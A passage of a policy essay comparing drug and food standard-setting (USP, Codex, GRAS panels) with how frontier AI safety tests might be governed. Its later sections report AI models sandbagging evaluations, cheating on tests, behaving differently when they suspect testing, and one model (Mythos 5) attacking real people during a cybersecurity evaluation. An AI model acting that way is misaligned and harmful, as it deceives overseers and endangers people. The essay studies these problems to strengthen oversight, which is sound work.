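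The European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and kept the ban after Codex adopted standards in 1995 that accepted most of the hormones in question. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body held that the duty to "base" measures on Codex standards did not require Europe to copy them, and that Europe was free to seek a higher level of protection. Europe still lost, because its ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. It did not lift the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European trade a year.

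An international AI standard would not automatically gain the same weight, because the food safety agreement names Codex and no comparable treaty names a body for AI. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, and it presumes that regulations that follow those standards do not obstruct trade unnecessarily. But that agreement covers goods, and developers mostly supply frontier models as online services.

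## Choosing who drafts and who votes, and limiting capture

Once a revised text can bind companies, the people who write it and vote on it have power over a whole industry, and companies and politicians both have reasons to want that power. A rule-making body is captured when it comes to favour the interests of those it regulates, or of the politicians who control it. A standards body cannot prevent capture just by excluding industry, because the chemists who know how a particular tablet breaks down often work for the company that makes it. Most bodies therefore let industry contribute and try to control who decides.

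### Roles on a USP committee

On most standards, only members of USP's expert committees vote. Under rules USP approved in February 2026, members serve as individuals and must not represent any outside interest, including an employer's. The rules do not stop drug company employees from joining. A member with a conflict of interest on a matter may not vote on it or take primary responsibility for it, but may give scientific information and join the discussion after disclosing the conflict. The definition of a conflict covers any financial or personal interest that would prevent impartial judgement, or would appear to.

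Expert panels and individual advisers help the committees with particular tasks, under looser rules. Panel members and advisers may represent a company if they disclose it, and they may work on a question in which they have a stake. Even a panel's chair may stay in place with a declared conflict. Neither panels nor advisers can approve a standard, so the firm that knows a product best can help design its test without voting on it. But a first draft shapes later ones, and a committee of volunteers may change little in a competent draft. As a partial safeguard, each panel must include at least one member of the committee it reports to, and must disclose its members' interests along with its recommendation.

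Government liaisons, such as FDA staff, may attend, read confidential papers and comment on any part of a standard, but they have no vote. Withholding the vote keeps the committee out of direct government control, and the FDA loses little by it, since it can object before a ballot and can replace an inadequate test under the drug law. But liaisons must leave while experts discuss confidential details of their conflicts of interest, so the agency that enforces a standard may never learn who had a stake in it.

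The public learns even less about experts' interests. Experts must file statements about their employment, research and memberships, but only USP staff and fellow volunteers may see them unless the law compels USP to release them. Confidentiality may make experts more candid about private clients, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a member should have abstained. Anyone may request the minutes, which must record conflicts and abstentions but leave out the closed parts of a meeting. Parts of a meeting may be closed to discuss members' conduct, among other reasons. The rosters in USP's *Expert Committees 2025* give members' names but not their employers.

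Abstentions can also leave very few people to decide. A ballot is valid if a majority of the committee returns it, and abstentions count towards that majority. The vaccines committee has twelve members, so seven returned ballots would be enough, even if five members abstained because of a conflict of interest and only two voted. The balloting rules set no minimum number of votes from members without a conflict.

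### Governments vote in Codex, with industry beside them

USP committee members may not represent outside interests, whereas Codex delegates represent their countries' interests. Each government picks its own delegation and may include company staff. Under the rules of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an adviser may cast the delegation's vote when standing in for the country's representative. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, a study of the Codex nutrition committee, notes that this applies to anyone in the delegation, so an industry employee could in principle cast a country's vote.

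Trade associations and campaign groups attend as observers. They speak, circulate papers and join the working groups that prepare drafts. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* counted 225 formal observers, of whom 140 represented industry interests and 13 represented public interests. When the labelling committee formed its first working group on front-of-pack nutrition labels, the observers included 14 industry bodies and four consumer and public health groups, according to *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling*.

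The most detailed recent count of attendance at the labelling committee covers its five meetings between 2016 and 2023. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, classified every attendee from the official meeting reports. On average, 16.1 per cent of national delegates came from industry, about 34 people per meeting, while 0.9 per cent, or two people, came from civil society. Health ministries supplied 13.5 per cent, and other government bodies, such as trade and agriculture ministries and food agencies, supplied 59.8 per cent. In an average year, six countries drew at least half of their delegation from industry. Coca-Cola had representatives in the delegations of 16 countries over the period. Industry's share of the observers is less certain, because it is 84.2 per cent in the study's abstract and 63.1 per cent in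 its results section.

Industry's share is larger when delegates and observers are counted together. For 2019, *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* puts it at a third of the labelling committee and more than 40 per cent of the nutrition committee, which sets standards for infant formula. *EU and Switzerland Try to Tackle Sweetness* puts it at 40 per cent for the nutrition committee's October 2024 meeting but gives no breakdown. That paper is by the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns against the marketing of formula.

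Industry did not get everything it wanted at that meeting. The Calorie Control Council, an industry observer, proposed a wider definition of dietary fibre, and the US supported it, but the committee dropped the proposal after the WHO's representative spoke against it, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 44th Session*. The committee also rejected a method for testing how sweet baby formula tastes, although a working group at the session had favoured taking it forward. IBFAN blames four exporting countries, which it says wanted to protect their formula sales. The US delegate's report gives technical reasons: the method was burdensome, nobody had validated it for this purpose, and the standard already limited sweetness. Only one of the US delegation's seven members was a non-government adviser, so counting industry staff would not settle which explanation is right.

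In the labelling dispute, the European Union, 13 countries and six observers opposed warnings such as "high in sugar", often arguing that they would harm trade. Excluding company staff from delegations would probably not have changed those governments' positions, because trade and agriculture officials hold similar ones. It would at least make clear whose positions they were. In November 2025 IBFAN (2025) asked the Commission for stricter conflict-of-interest rules, but a rule like USP's would be hard to apply to delegates whose job is to represent an interest.

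### Ingredient safety, where the company picks the judges

The United States lets food companies choose who judges the safety of some of their own ingredients. Since 1958 new food additives have needed FDA approval, except for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Congress had ingredients like vinegar in mind. The FDA lets a company decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies, and the company does not have to tell the agency.

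Thomas Neltner and colleagues studied who made the 451 of these decisions that companies voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of them, according to *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013), a summary by The Pew Charitable Trusts, which employed several of the researchers. An employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made another 13 per cent. Expert panels chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants made the remaining 64 per cent. Of the 290 panels, 225 included at least one of the same ten people. The Food Packaging Forum reports that one person sat on 128 panels and that no independent third party chose the experts in any of the 451 cases.

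A defender quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are 'ubiquitous' in GRAS determinations, alleges study* said that the most frequent panellist was a distinguished toxicologist and former journal editor, and that his involvement ought to reassure critics. He may well have been the best person available, but the study shows that a panellist who wanted more work had a reason to keep manufacturers satisfied. It measured relationships and did not test whether any ingredient was unsafe, so it cannot show that the panels reached wrong answers.

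The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 advising companies to assemble a new panel for each case and to keep the organisers off it. In *Out of balance*, Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020. Seven people held 46 per cent of the 732 panel seats, and the manufacturer's own employees made 30 per cent of the decisions. None of the panels from 2018 to 2020 followed the guidance, and one consulting firm's managing partner regularly sat on panels that her firm convened. Two of the three researchers had worked on the 2013 study, so this is not an independent check, but others can repeat the count from the same public notices. The guidance was voluntary and still a draft at the time, which probably explains much of the result.

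### Keeping a rival out by delay

Companies can also bend a standard-setting process by slowing it down. Until September 2006, if USP changed a draft after publishing it for comment, even to make a small correction that a commenter had suggested, it had to publish the draft again and take another round of comments. Drafts often went through several rounds, according to two USP executives writing in Pharmaceutical Technology (*USP's Work Plan and New Revision Approaches*, 2006). They reported that some "second-entry" manufacturers, which bring out later versions of existing medicines, complained that others were exploiting the rule to delay their monographs and keep their products off the US market. The executives gave no number of cases and were presenting their own reform, so the scale of the abuse is unclear.

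The reform let a committee revise a draft in response to comments and adopt it without publishing it again, as long as it summarised and answered the comments. Under the 2026 rules, a committee can adopt a revised draft without republishing it if the edits add no requirement and make none stricter than in the published draft. This protects manufacturers from tighter limits they never saw. Patients have no matching protection, because a committee may loosen a limit after hearing from companies and adopt it without a second round of comments.

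For AI safety tests, the more important safeguard would be a second review of any edit that weakens the test. A developer whose next model might fail would gain from delay, so there should be only one such review, and it should be short.

### Who pays

USP earns most of its income by selling reference standards and subscriptions to its texts. When a committee writes a new reference standard into a monograph, it creates a product that USP will sell to every laboratory running the test. USP's conflict rules do not address this. They define a conflict partly as an interest that would stop an expert "acting in the best interest of USP", so a preference for USP's own sales would not count. The chair of the Council of Experts, who is USP's chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final ruling on disputed conflicts and approves every committee appointment.

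None of this shows that USP's sales of reference samples have swayed a vote. Characterising the samples is expensive, and selling them to thousands of laboratories leaves USP less dependent on any one company, or on a government's yearly budget, than donations or grants would. An AI standards body might similarly sell secret test questions or licences to run an evaluation. If it depended on those sales, it would have a reason to prefer its own tests over better free ones.

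FAO and WHO fund Codex's general running costs, but a country that chairs a committee pays for that committee, and governments pay for the drafting they take on. This favours rich countries. Boatwright and colleagues found that high-income countries made up 48 per cent of those attending the labelling committee, and low-income countries 5 per cent. A trust fund helps poorer countries take part. IBFAN accepts that the fund is short of money but wants the Codex manual to bar private contributions to it.

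Cheaper attendance does not by itself correct the imbalance. When the labelling committee met online in 2021, participation rose by about half in most categories but not among civil society groups. Taking part also requires staff with time to read drafts and prepare comments.

### Dismissing the experts

Politicians who control an expert body's membership can capture it more quickly than companies can. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines. Once the agency adopts a recommendation, federal law requires most private health insurers to cover the vaccine without charge, so the committee's advice has legal consequences much as a pharmacopoeia's text does.

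On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 committee members, and two days later he named eight replacements. He justified the dismissals by saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust. The committee already had rules requiring members to declare interests and abstain, and he could have tightened them without removing everyone. Several of the new members had publicly criticised Covid vaccines. In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the advice that every newborn should receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

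Medical groups sued, and a federal court halted the new appointments, but the committee had already changed national advice by then. The administration appealed in May 2026, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that appeals judges questioned parts of the order, and that one said he could not tell what authority the order rested on. The plaintiffs are continuing the case, according to the American Public Health Association's *APHA lawsuit against Trump administration vaccine schedule, reconstituted ACIP gains steam*.

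No minister can do this to USP. Its board can remove a member of the Council of Experts only for cause and on the Council's recommendation, and committee members can also be removed only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect. In Codex and the European Pharmacopoeia, a government can replace only its own delegates, so one country's politics cannot overturn the whole body.

American constitutional law makes this protection difficult to copy inside government. Later in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a separate panel whose recommendations on preventive care bind insurers, largely because the health secretary can remove its members at will and review their decisions. The same power of removal would also let a secretary purge the panel. A private AI standards body whose drafts need a public agency's approval would avoid some of that danger. The agency could reject a text but could not dismiss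 the people who wrote it, and a rejection would be easier to see and challenge if the law required the agency to publish its reasons.

### Who writes Europe's AI code and standards

In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to draft its code of practice on general-purpose AI, instead of letting companies draft it. The Office had asked for candidates without interests that could compromise their independence, and it chose mostly academics and policy researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, led the group on technical risk mitigation. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on company governance. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment but did not vote. The chairs decided what to change, and the Commission and the member states judged whether the result was adequate.

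The main complaint was about access. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less chance to press their views. Civil society groups also protested when the third draft moved several risks to fundamental rights onto a list that companies only had to consider. The Commission defended the process by saying that the code is mainly addressed to developers, who know what is workable, and that every participant could submit written comments.

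Meta refused to sign the finished code, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta's refusal suggests that developers did not get everything they wanted, but they may still have influenced the text, since a company can win concessions and still dislike the result. The drafts are public, so outsiders can trace what changed between rounds, though not always who asked for it.

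The process for harmonised standards looks more like Codex. In 2021 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to it and vote on its drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that, of the 143 members it examined, 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society. These figures come from a campaign group, but they fit how the work is funded, since employers normally pay for an expert's time and large companies can afford it most easily.

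Supporters of the system answer that standards fail when nobody who builds the products has helped write them. Anyone can apply through a national body, and the EU helps fund organisations that speak for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. These organisations can comment but cannot vote on the final text. The stronger safeguard is the Commission's power to withhold the legal benefit of a standard it finds inadequate, although using that power would cause further delay.

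### A small pool of experts and a few employers

USP's abstention rule works because most conflicts are narrow. Its 2006 edition had more than 4,000 monographs, and a chemist at one drug company has a direct stake in only some of them. A safety test for frontier AI applies to all of the few frontier developers at once. Their employees would have a conflict on every ballot, because they could vote to spare their employer a cost or to impose one on a competitor. Under USP's definition of a conflict, they could join the committee but would have to abstain from every vote.

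The remaining candidates can also have conflicts of interest. University researchers may depend on developers for access to models, free computing or grants. Former employees often hold shares in the company they left, and younger researchers may hope to work for a developer. A definition of conflict that excluded all of these people might leave a committee without anyone who had tested a leading model at full scale. Excluding only current employees would admit people with large fortunes tied to one developer.

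Article 68 of the EU AI Act similarly requires members of the scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, to be independent of any provider of AI systems. This rule is reasonable for an advisory body, which can consult company staff without making them members, and even more necessary for a body that votes.

USP's division between voting committees and advisory panels would suit AI, with some changes. Developers' staff could sit on the panels and explain how a test behaves on their models, but developers' current employees and shareholders would stay off the voting committee. USP relies on volunteers, but an AI body would need to pay its voting members, because most people with the right skills would otherwise depend on an employer with a stake in the result. It should publish these members' declarations of interest, since almost everyone in such a small field will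 have some connection that outsiders would want to weigh. It should also require a minimum number of votes from members without a conflict.

Toxicology has many more experts than frontier AI evaluation, yet seven people took almost half the seats on the ingredient panels because manufacturers and their consultants chose the members. The yearly audits in Illinois will give auditors a similar reason to please the developers that hire them. A state agency could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for the audits, much as New York will charge them for running its office.

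## Deciding what evidence justifies a change

A committee with no conflicts of interest can still adopt a bad limit if its data are poor. To guard against this in medicines, USP expects anyone requesting a revision to supply the data and, often, a physical sample. For food, the Codex Alimentarius Commission takes its evidence from scientists who have no say in the final limit.

### What must accompany a request to USP

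Anyone may propose a change to a USP standard, but according to USP's *FAQs* the proposal must be in writing, with an explanation and supporting data. USP staff judge how relevant, urgent and well supported each proposal is, and may refuse one that departs substantially from the submission guideline.

USP publishes a checklist for monographs on conventional drugs. A company that wanted to change the salicylic acid test for aspirin tablets, for example, would need to send:

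- the limits it proposes, which the tablets must meet until the end of their shelf life
- the full test procedure, including the brand and grade of each chemical
- its reasons for the change
- data showing that the test works
- data on how the tablets change in storage
- results from at least three production-scale batches

These requirements make it harder to base a national limit on one unusually good batch. The shelf-life figure matters because aspirin keeps breaking down in the packet, so a limit that only fresh tablets could meet would make older stock illegal.

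Validation means showing that a test works. USP's general chapter *Validation of Compendial Procedures* lists the properties a laboratory typically has to check. They include accuracy (the results are close to the true value), precision (repeated runs agree), specificity (the test responds to the right substance and not to similar ones), the detection limit (the smallest amount the test can pick up) and robustness (small changes in conditions do not alter the result). For some tests the company must also deliberately degrade samples and show that the test can tell the drug from its breakdown products. USP's own laboratories may try the procedure but are not required to.

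Many tests compare the product with a reference standard, so USP asks the company to donate the raw material for the standard. It usually asks for 250 grams of the drug and 10 to 25 grams of an impurity. If the company cannot provide that much, USP may have to find another source, which can delay the revision.

Under USP's 2026 rules, a draft that depends on a new reference standard normally cannot go out for comment until USP has received suitable bulk material, and the final text normally has to wait until the finished standard is available. The chair of the Council of Experts can waive either condition. The expert committee votes on both the wording and the suitability of the material, and it must have all the supporting information before the ballot. For the Food Chemicals Codex, USP's book of food ingredient specifications, USP may publish the final text before the new standard exists,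 but the part that needs the standard has no effect until then.

Under both sets of rules, laboratories are normally not legally required to run a test if they cannot buy the materials for it. But this means a shortage of a few grams of one impurity can delay a revision that everyone agrees is needed.

### Data the regulator cannot pass on

The FDA already holds much of the data USP needs, because companies submit it when they apply to sell a drug. But in *FDA's Participation in USP-NF Revision Process*, Nithyanandan (2025), who directs the FDA staff who deal with pharmacopoeias, explained that the agency is not allowed to disclose the specific information a revision requires. It treats a company's impurity data and limits as confidential unless they are already public. FDA reviewers can tell USP that a section of a draft has a problem and suggest that it contact the manufacturers, but they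 cannot tell USP what the right number would be.

The reviewers also compare each draft with only a sample of the applications on file, and Nithyanandan calls checking every application impractical. A proposed limit could therefore conflict with an approved product without anyone at the FDA noticing.

USP fills the gap by posting calls for data and writing to companies known to have approved products. If they do not respond, the committee may adopt the draft anyway, according to *Strengthening Your Compendial Strategy* (Vankoski, 2025), a presentation by USP's director of industry engagement. A company that did not respond may then find that its approved product fails the new standard, and it will have to request a correction without knowing how long that will take. This gives manufacturers a good reason to respond, but not necessarily to volunteer data that would justify a tighter limit.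 Nithyanandan asked companies not to petition for wider limits when their products can already meet the proposed ones.

The separation between the two bodies can also leave each waiting for the other. The FDA cannot approve an application for a drug that does not comply with its monograph, and USP cannot change the monograph to suit a drug that the FDA has not approved. This delays approvals, including those for generic drugs. Under the Pending Monograph Process, the company takes its data to USP while the FDA is still reviewing the application. According to USP's *FAQs* on the process, the revised text becomes official only after an expert committee has approved it and the FDA has approved a matching application. The FDA discloses no secrets, because the company has given the same information to both bodies.

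### From a rat study to a can of diet drink

Companies supply the drug data because a drug's purity depends on how the company makes it. A food limit depends more on what a substance does to the people who eat it. Codex calls the scientists' estimate of the danger "risk assessment" and the governments' decision on what to allow "risk management".

The sweetener aspartame shows how the scientists arrive at a number. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), the panel that advises Codex on additives, set the limit in 1981. It relied on a study in which rats ate aspartame for 104 weeks. The highest dose in the study was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the researchers saw no harm at that dose. The calculation then runs as follows:

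1. Divide 4,000 by 100, which gives 40 milligrams per kilogram a day. By convention, the 100 combines a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats and another ten in case some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk.
2. Multiply by body weight. A 70-kilogram adult may have 40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day.
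3. Divide by the content of a can of diet drink. At 300 milligrams a can, the adult reaches the limit after a little over nine cans, and at 200 milligrams after 14.

A child who weighs 20 kilograms may have 800 milligrams of aspartame a day, roughly the amount in three to four cans of diet soda. The highest dose in the study was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, so the study did not find the dose at which aspartame begins to harm rats. A study with higher doses might have supported a higher limit. The FDA, using its own reading of the animal studies, allows 50 milligrams per kilogram. A limit therefore depends partly on which doses the researchers chose and which study the assessors preferred. But anyone can follow the arithmetic, and the customary safety factor of 100 leaves less room to bargain over the margin for a particular additive.

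On 14 July 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". On the same day the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) published a new review that left the daily limit at 40 mg per kg of body weight. The two findings are compatible because the bodies were answering different questions, as WHO's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) explains. IARC judges how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, whatever the exposure. It put aspartame in Group 2B, the third highest of four categories, which it generally uses when the evidence is limited. JECFA estimates how likely harm is at the amounts people consume.

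JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2023) gives the reasons for keeping the limit. The panel found deficiencies in all twelve animal cancer studies it examined. Only the studies by Soffritti and colleagues had found an increase in cancer. The panel set those aside, mainly because most of the animals were kept until they died naturally, and tumours become more common with age whatever an animal eats. Some studies that followed large groups of people had found more liver, breast or blood cancers among those who consumed aspartame, but the results were not consistent for any particular cancer. The panel could not rule out other explanations, such as people switching to diet drinks because they were already unwell. It also estimated for the first time how much aspartame people consume. Among high consumers, adults took in up to 12 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and children up to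 20, which is half the limit.

JECFA was arguably harder on the positive studies than on the old rat study it relied on, which it described only as close to meeting current testing guidelines. But its conclusion also rests on how the body handles aspartame. The gut breaks aspartame down completely into substances that common foods also release, so the sweetener itself never reaches the bloodstream, and JECFA found no plausible way for it to cause cancer.

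In the same review, JECFA did replace the method for measuring aspartame's purity with a more modern one, and it added a limit on certain impurities. A test method and an intake limit can change independently, because a new method needs validation data and a new limit needs evidence about harm.

Setting limits was then up to governments. Codex allows up to 600 milligrams of aspartame per kilogram of soft drink, or about 200 in a 330-millilitre can. Food Standards Australia New Zealand, which writes the food standards for both countries, assured consumers in its *Media statement on aspartame* (2023) that those standards matched international benchmarks. A government could have chosen a stricter limit for reasons outside JECFA's task, for instance because children drink a lot of diet soda, or a looser one because sweeteners replace sugar. Separating the safety assessment from the choice of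 limit lets the public see which part of a decision was scientific and which was political.

At the same meeting, JECFA also withdrew its specifications for one flavouring because the information it needed to finish a safety review had not arrived in time.

### Who does each job for AI

Frontier AI has no separate body that sets limits on risk, so a developer usually both assesses the risk and sets the limits. For example, between two of its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic revised the thresholds in its safety policy for the automation of AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). The state laws require a company to publish its reasons for a material change, but they do not specify what data must support the change.

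AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the 4,000 milligrams. A toxicologist can give rats far more of a substance than any person would eat, find a dose that does no harm and divide it by 100. An evaluator can measure how many steps of a dangerous task a model completes, but nobody has established how a given score translates into a probability of harm, so dividing the score by 100 has no clear meaning yet. Some developers set an "early warning" threshold below the level they consider dangerous. This serves a similar purpose to JECFA's factor, but they choose the gap by judgement.

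For now, the medicines model is more useful for AI than the food model. USP's checklist is for judging whether a measurement is sound, and AI evaluators can work on that before anyone agrees on the AI equivalent of a safe dose.

### What a capability test would need

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get it to perform a task. Its written procedure would have to specify the exact version of the model, the tools it may use, the number of attempts, the time and computing power allowed, and the scoring rules. These details can change the result, just as the choice of equipment can change the result of a chemical test. USP asks for the brand name of the separating column used in a validation because of this effect of equipment.

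Evaluators would also need to know how often the test is wrong. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, built an automated monitor to detect models cheating in its evaluations. Staff adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on cheating that people had identified by hand. They reported the results as a minimum because the monitor could still overlook some cheating.

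A measurement's error can be too large for a legal limit. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks. A law that banned models above 40 hours could not have been applied to that result. METR (2026) reasonably used time horizons as one piece of evidence among several when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about the same model.

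The third requirement is a way to bring out everything the model can do. A laboratory can dissolve a whole tablet and measure what is in it, but a test of a model reveals only the abilities that the tester's prompts, tools and patience draw out. A capable model scores low when the set-up is weak, and a developer that wants to keep its model below a threshold has little reason to improve it.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. In an exercise AISI published that month, one team trained several models, some of them to hide their ability, and a second team tried to work out which ones. The second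 team tried ten methods, and none could reliably do this. One of the methods, further training on a single correct example of the task, restored the underperforming models to full strength, but it also improved some of the others, so it could not identify which models had been hiding their ability. That matters less for a capability test, since the regulator mainly needs to know a model's full ability, not whether the model was concealing it.

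The models in that exercise come close to being reference standards, because their makers had planted the hidden behaviour and so knew what each one could do. A regulator could require anyone proposing a new test to run it first on a model with a known hidden ability and report whether it found that ability. Unlike a vial of aspirin, a model can be copied without running out. But a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, and a reference model will resemble frontier models less each year.

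### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aspirin tablet, a language model can work out that it is probably being tested and might behave differently as a result. This matters most for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has the chance to do otherwise. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

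That figure covers only how often the model raised the possibility, and does not measure how often it acted differently as a result. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 came closer. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Anthropic models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

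The complaint that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test is a good one. Chemists can correct for a scale that reads two grams too high, but not for one that is wrong by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. One way to measure the effect is to suppress the model's internal signs that it is being tested, run the same scenario again and compare the results, though the suppression may disturb other behaviour too. Another is to collect evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Car regulators turned to similar evidence after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. The EU now requires measurements on the road as well.

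Until evaluators can measure the effect, bad behaviour from a model that suspects a test is still useful evidence. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation, since that belief may be wrong. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being watched should count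 for less.

### Tests that end up in the training data

USP publishes its tests so that every manufacturer can run them. Publishing an AI test can raise a model's score by accident, because the developer may have trained the model on internet text that included the questions. The closest equivalent in drugs is deliberate fraud, in which someone chooses an adulterant because it will pass the published test. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little drop.

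Tests can also understate dangerous abilities. A developer that knows the questions in a biological weapons test could train its model to fail or refuse them without removing the underlying knowledge.

A standards body could publish the method, the scoring rules, a few examples and the measured error, but keep the actual questions secret. Developers could not then check their own results in advance, so the body or an approved laboratory would have to run the test. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer also receives each question, and the body would need an enforceable promise that nobody will store the questions or train on them.

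Some questions will leak anyway, so the body will have to replace them. It could adapt the procedure USP uses to replace a reference standard when stocks run low. The Council of Experts may let staff approve the new lot without a committee vote, under guidelines that the Council oversees. Staff could likewise approve a new set of questions if they had shown that models score about the same on it as on the old set. A change that made the test harder or easier would still go to the voting committee.

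### Evidence that developers hold

The FDA's difficulty with confidential data has a close parallel in AI. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, relying on material that the public could not see. Its March review listed public and non-public evidence separately. METR published its review of the February risk report in two versions because Anthropic planned to change the public report, and said it would publish another if the final changes affected its opinions. This suggests that an outside reviewer can influence what a company publishes.

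The terms varied with each engagement. For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

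METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data, and could redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a fuller assessment published the same day, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

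Readers of these reviews can therefore learn that evidence is missing, and roughly how much it matters, but they can't judge the evidence itself. This is better than leaving the gap unmarked. METR included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A drug company must show the FDA its data before it can sell a drug, while METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it. California's SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers closer to the FDA's, since the Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself.

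The evidence for AI rules should not all be published either, because details of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone who wants to use that pathogen, whereas a drug's impurity profile mainly helps a rival manufacturer. A standards body for AI would need staff who are allowed to see confidential evidence and also write the standard. The FDA and USP have had to work without that combination.

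### Which evidence rules could bind now

USP has recently separated test methods from limits, an approach that would suit AI. In June 2026 it released draft standards for several biological drugs, including the cancer medicines rituximab and bevacizumab. PharmTech (2026) reports that the drafts contain test methods but no limits, which USP leaves to the regulator reviewing each product, and that physical reference standards accompany the first set. USP publishes these "emerging standards" for comment, and they are not binding. They are a precedent for publishing methods before limits, but a legislature would have to give AI standards legal force.

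A law could already require a developer that proposes adding or dropping a capability test to submit what USP asks of a drug company: a procedure others can repeat, the reasons for the change, the results of repeated runs and an estimate of the error. The developer would provide access to the model where a drug company provides bulk material, and would also have to record how hard it tried to bring out the model's ability. If it did not answer a request for data by a deadline, the standards body could go ahead without it, as a USP committee can.

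For alignment evaluations, a rule could require developers to report how often a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested and what they did to measure the effect. It could also adopt the recommendation to count bad behaviour whether or not the model thought the situation was real. Any outside review could include a statement like METR's about redactions, and the regulator could have the right to see what the company removed.

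Safety rules should not set numerical limits on dangerous abilities until the tests have a much narrower error range than 6 to 98 hours and some evidence connects the scores to harm. A rule that treated a clean alignment evaluation as proof of safety would be worse than no rule, because the models best at recognising tests would pass most easily.

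## Running the ordinary revision cycle

Once a committee has the data it needs, a change must go through drafting, public comment, a vote and a waiting period before it takes effect. Pharmacopoeias and the Codex Alimentarius fix the length of some of these stages but not others. Their written rules therefore set only a minimum total time, and revisions usually take longer.

### USP's ordinary route

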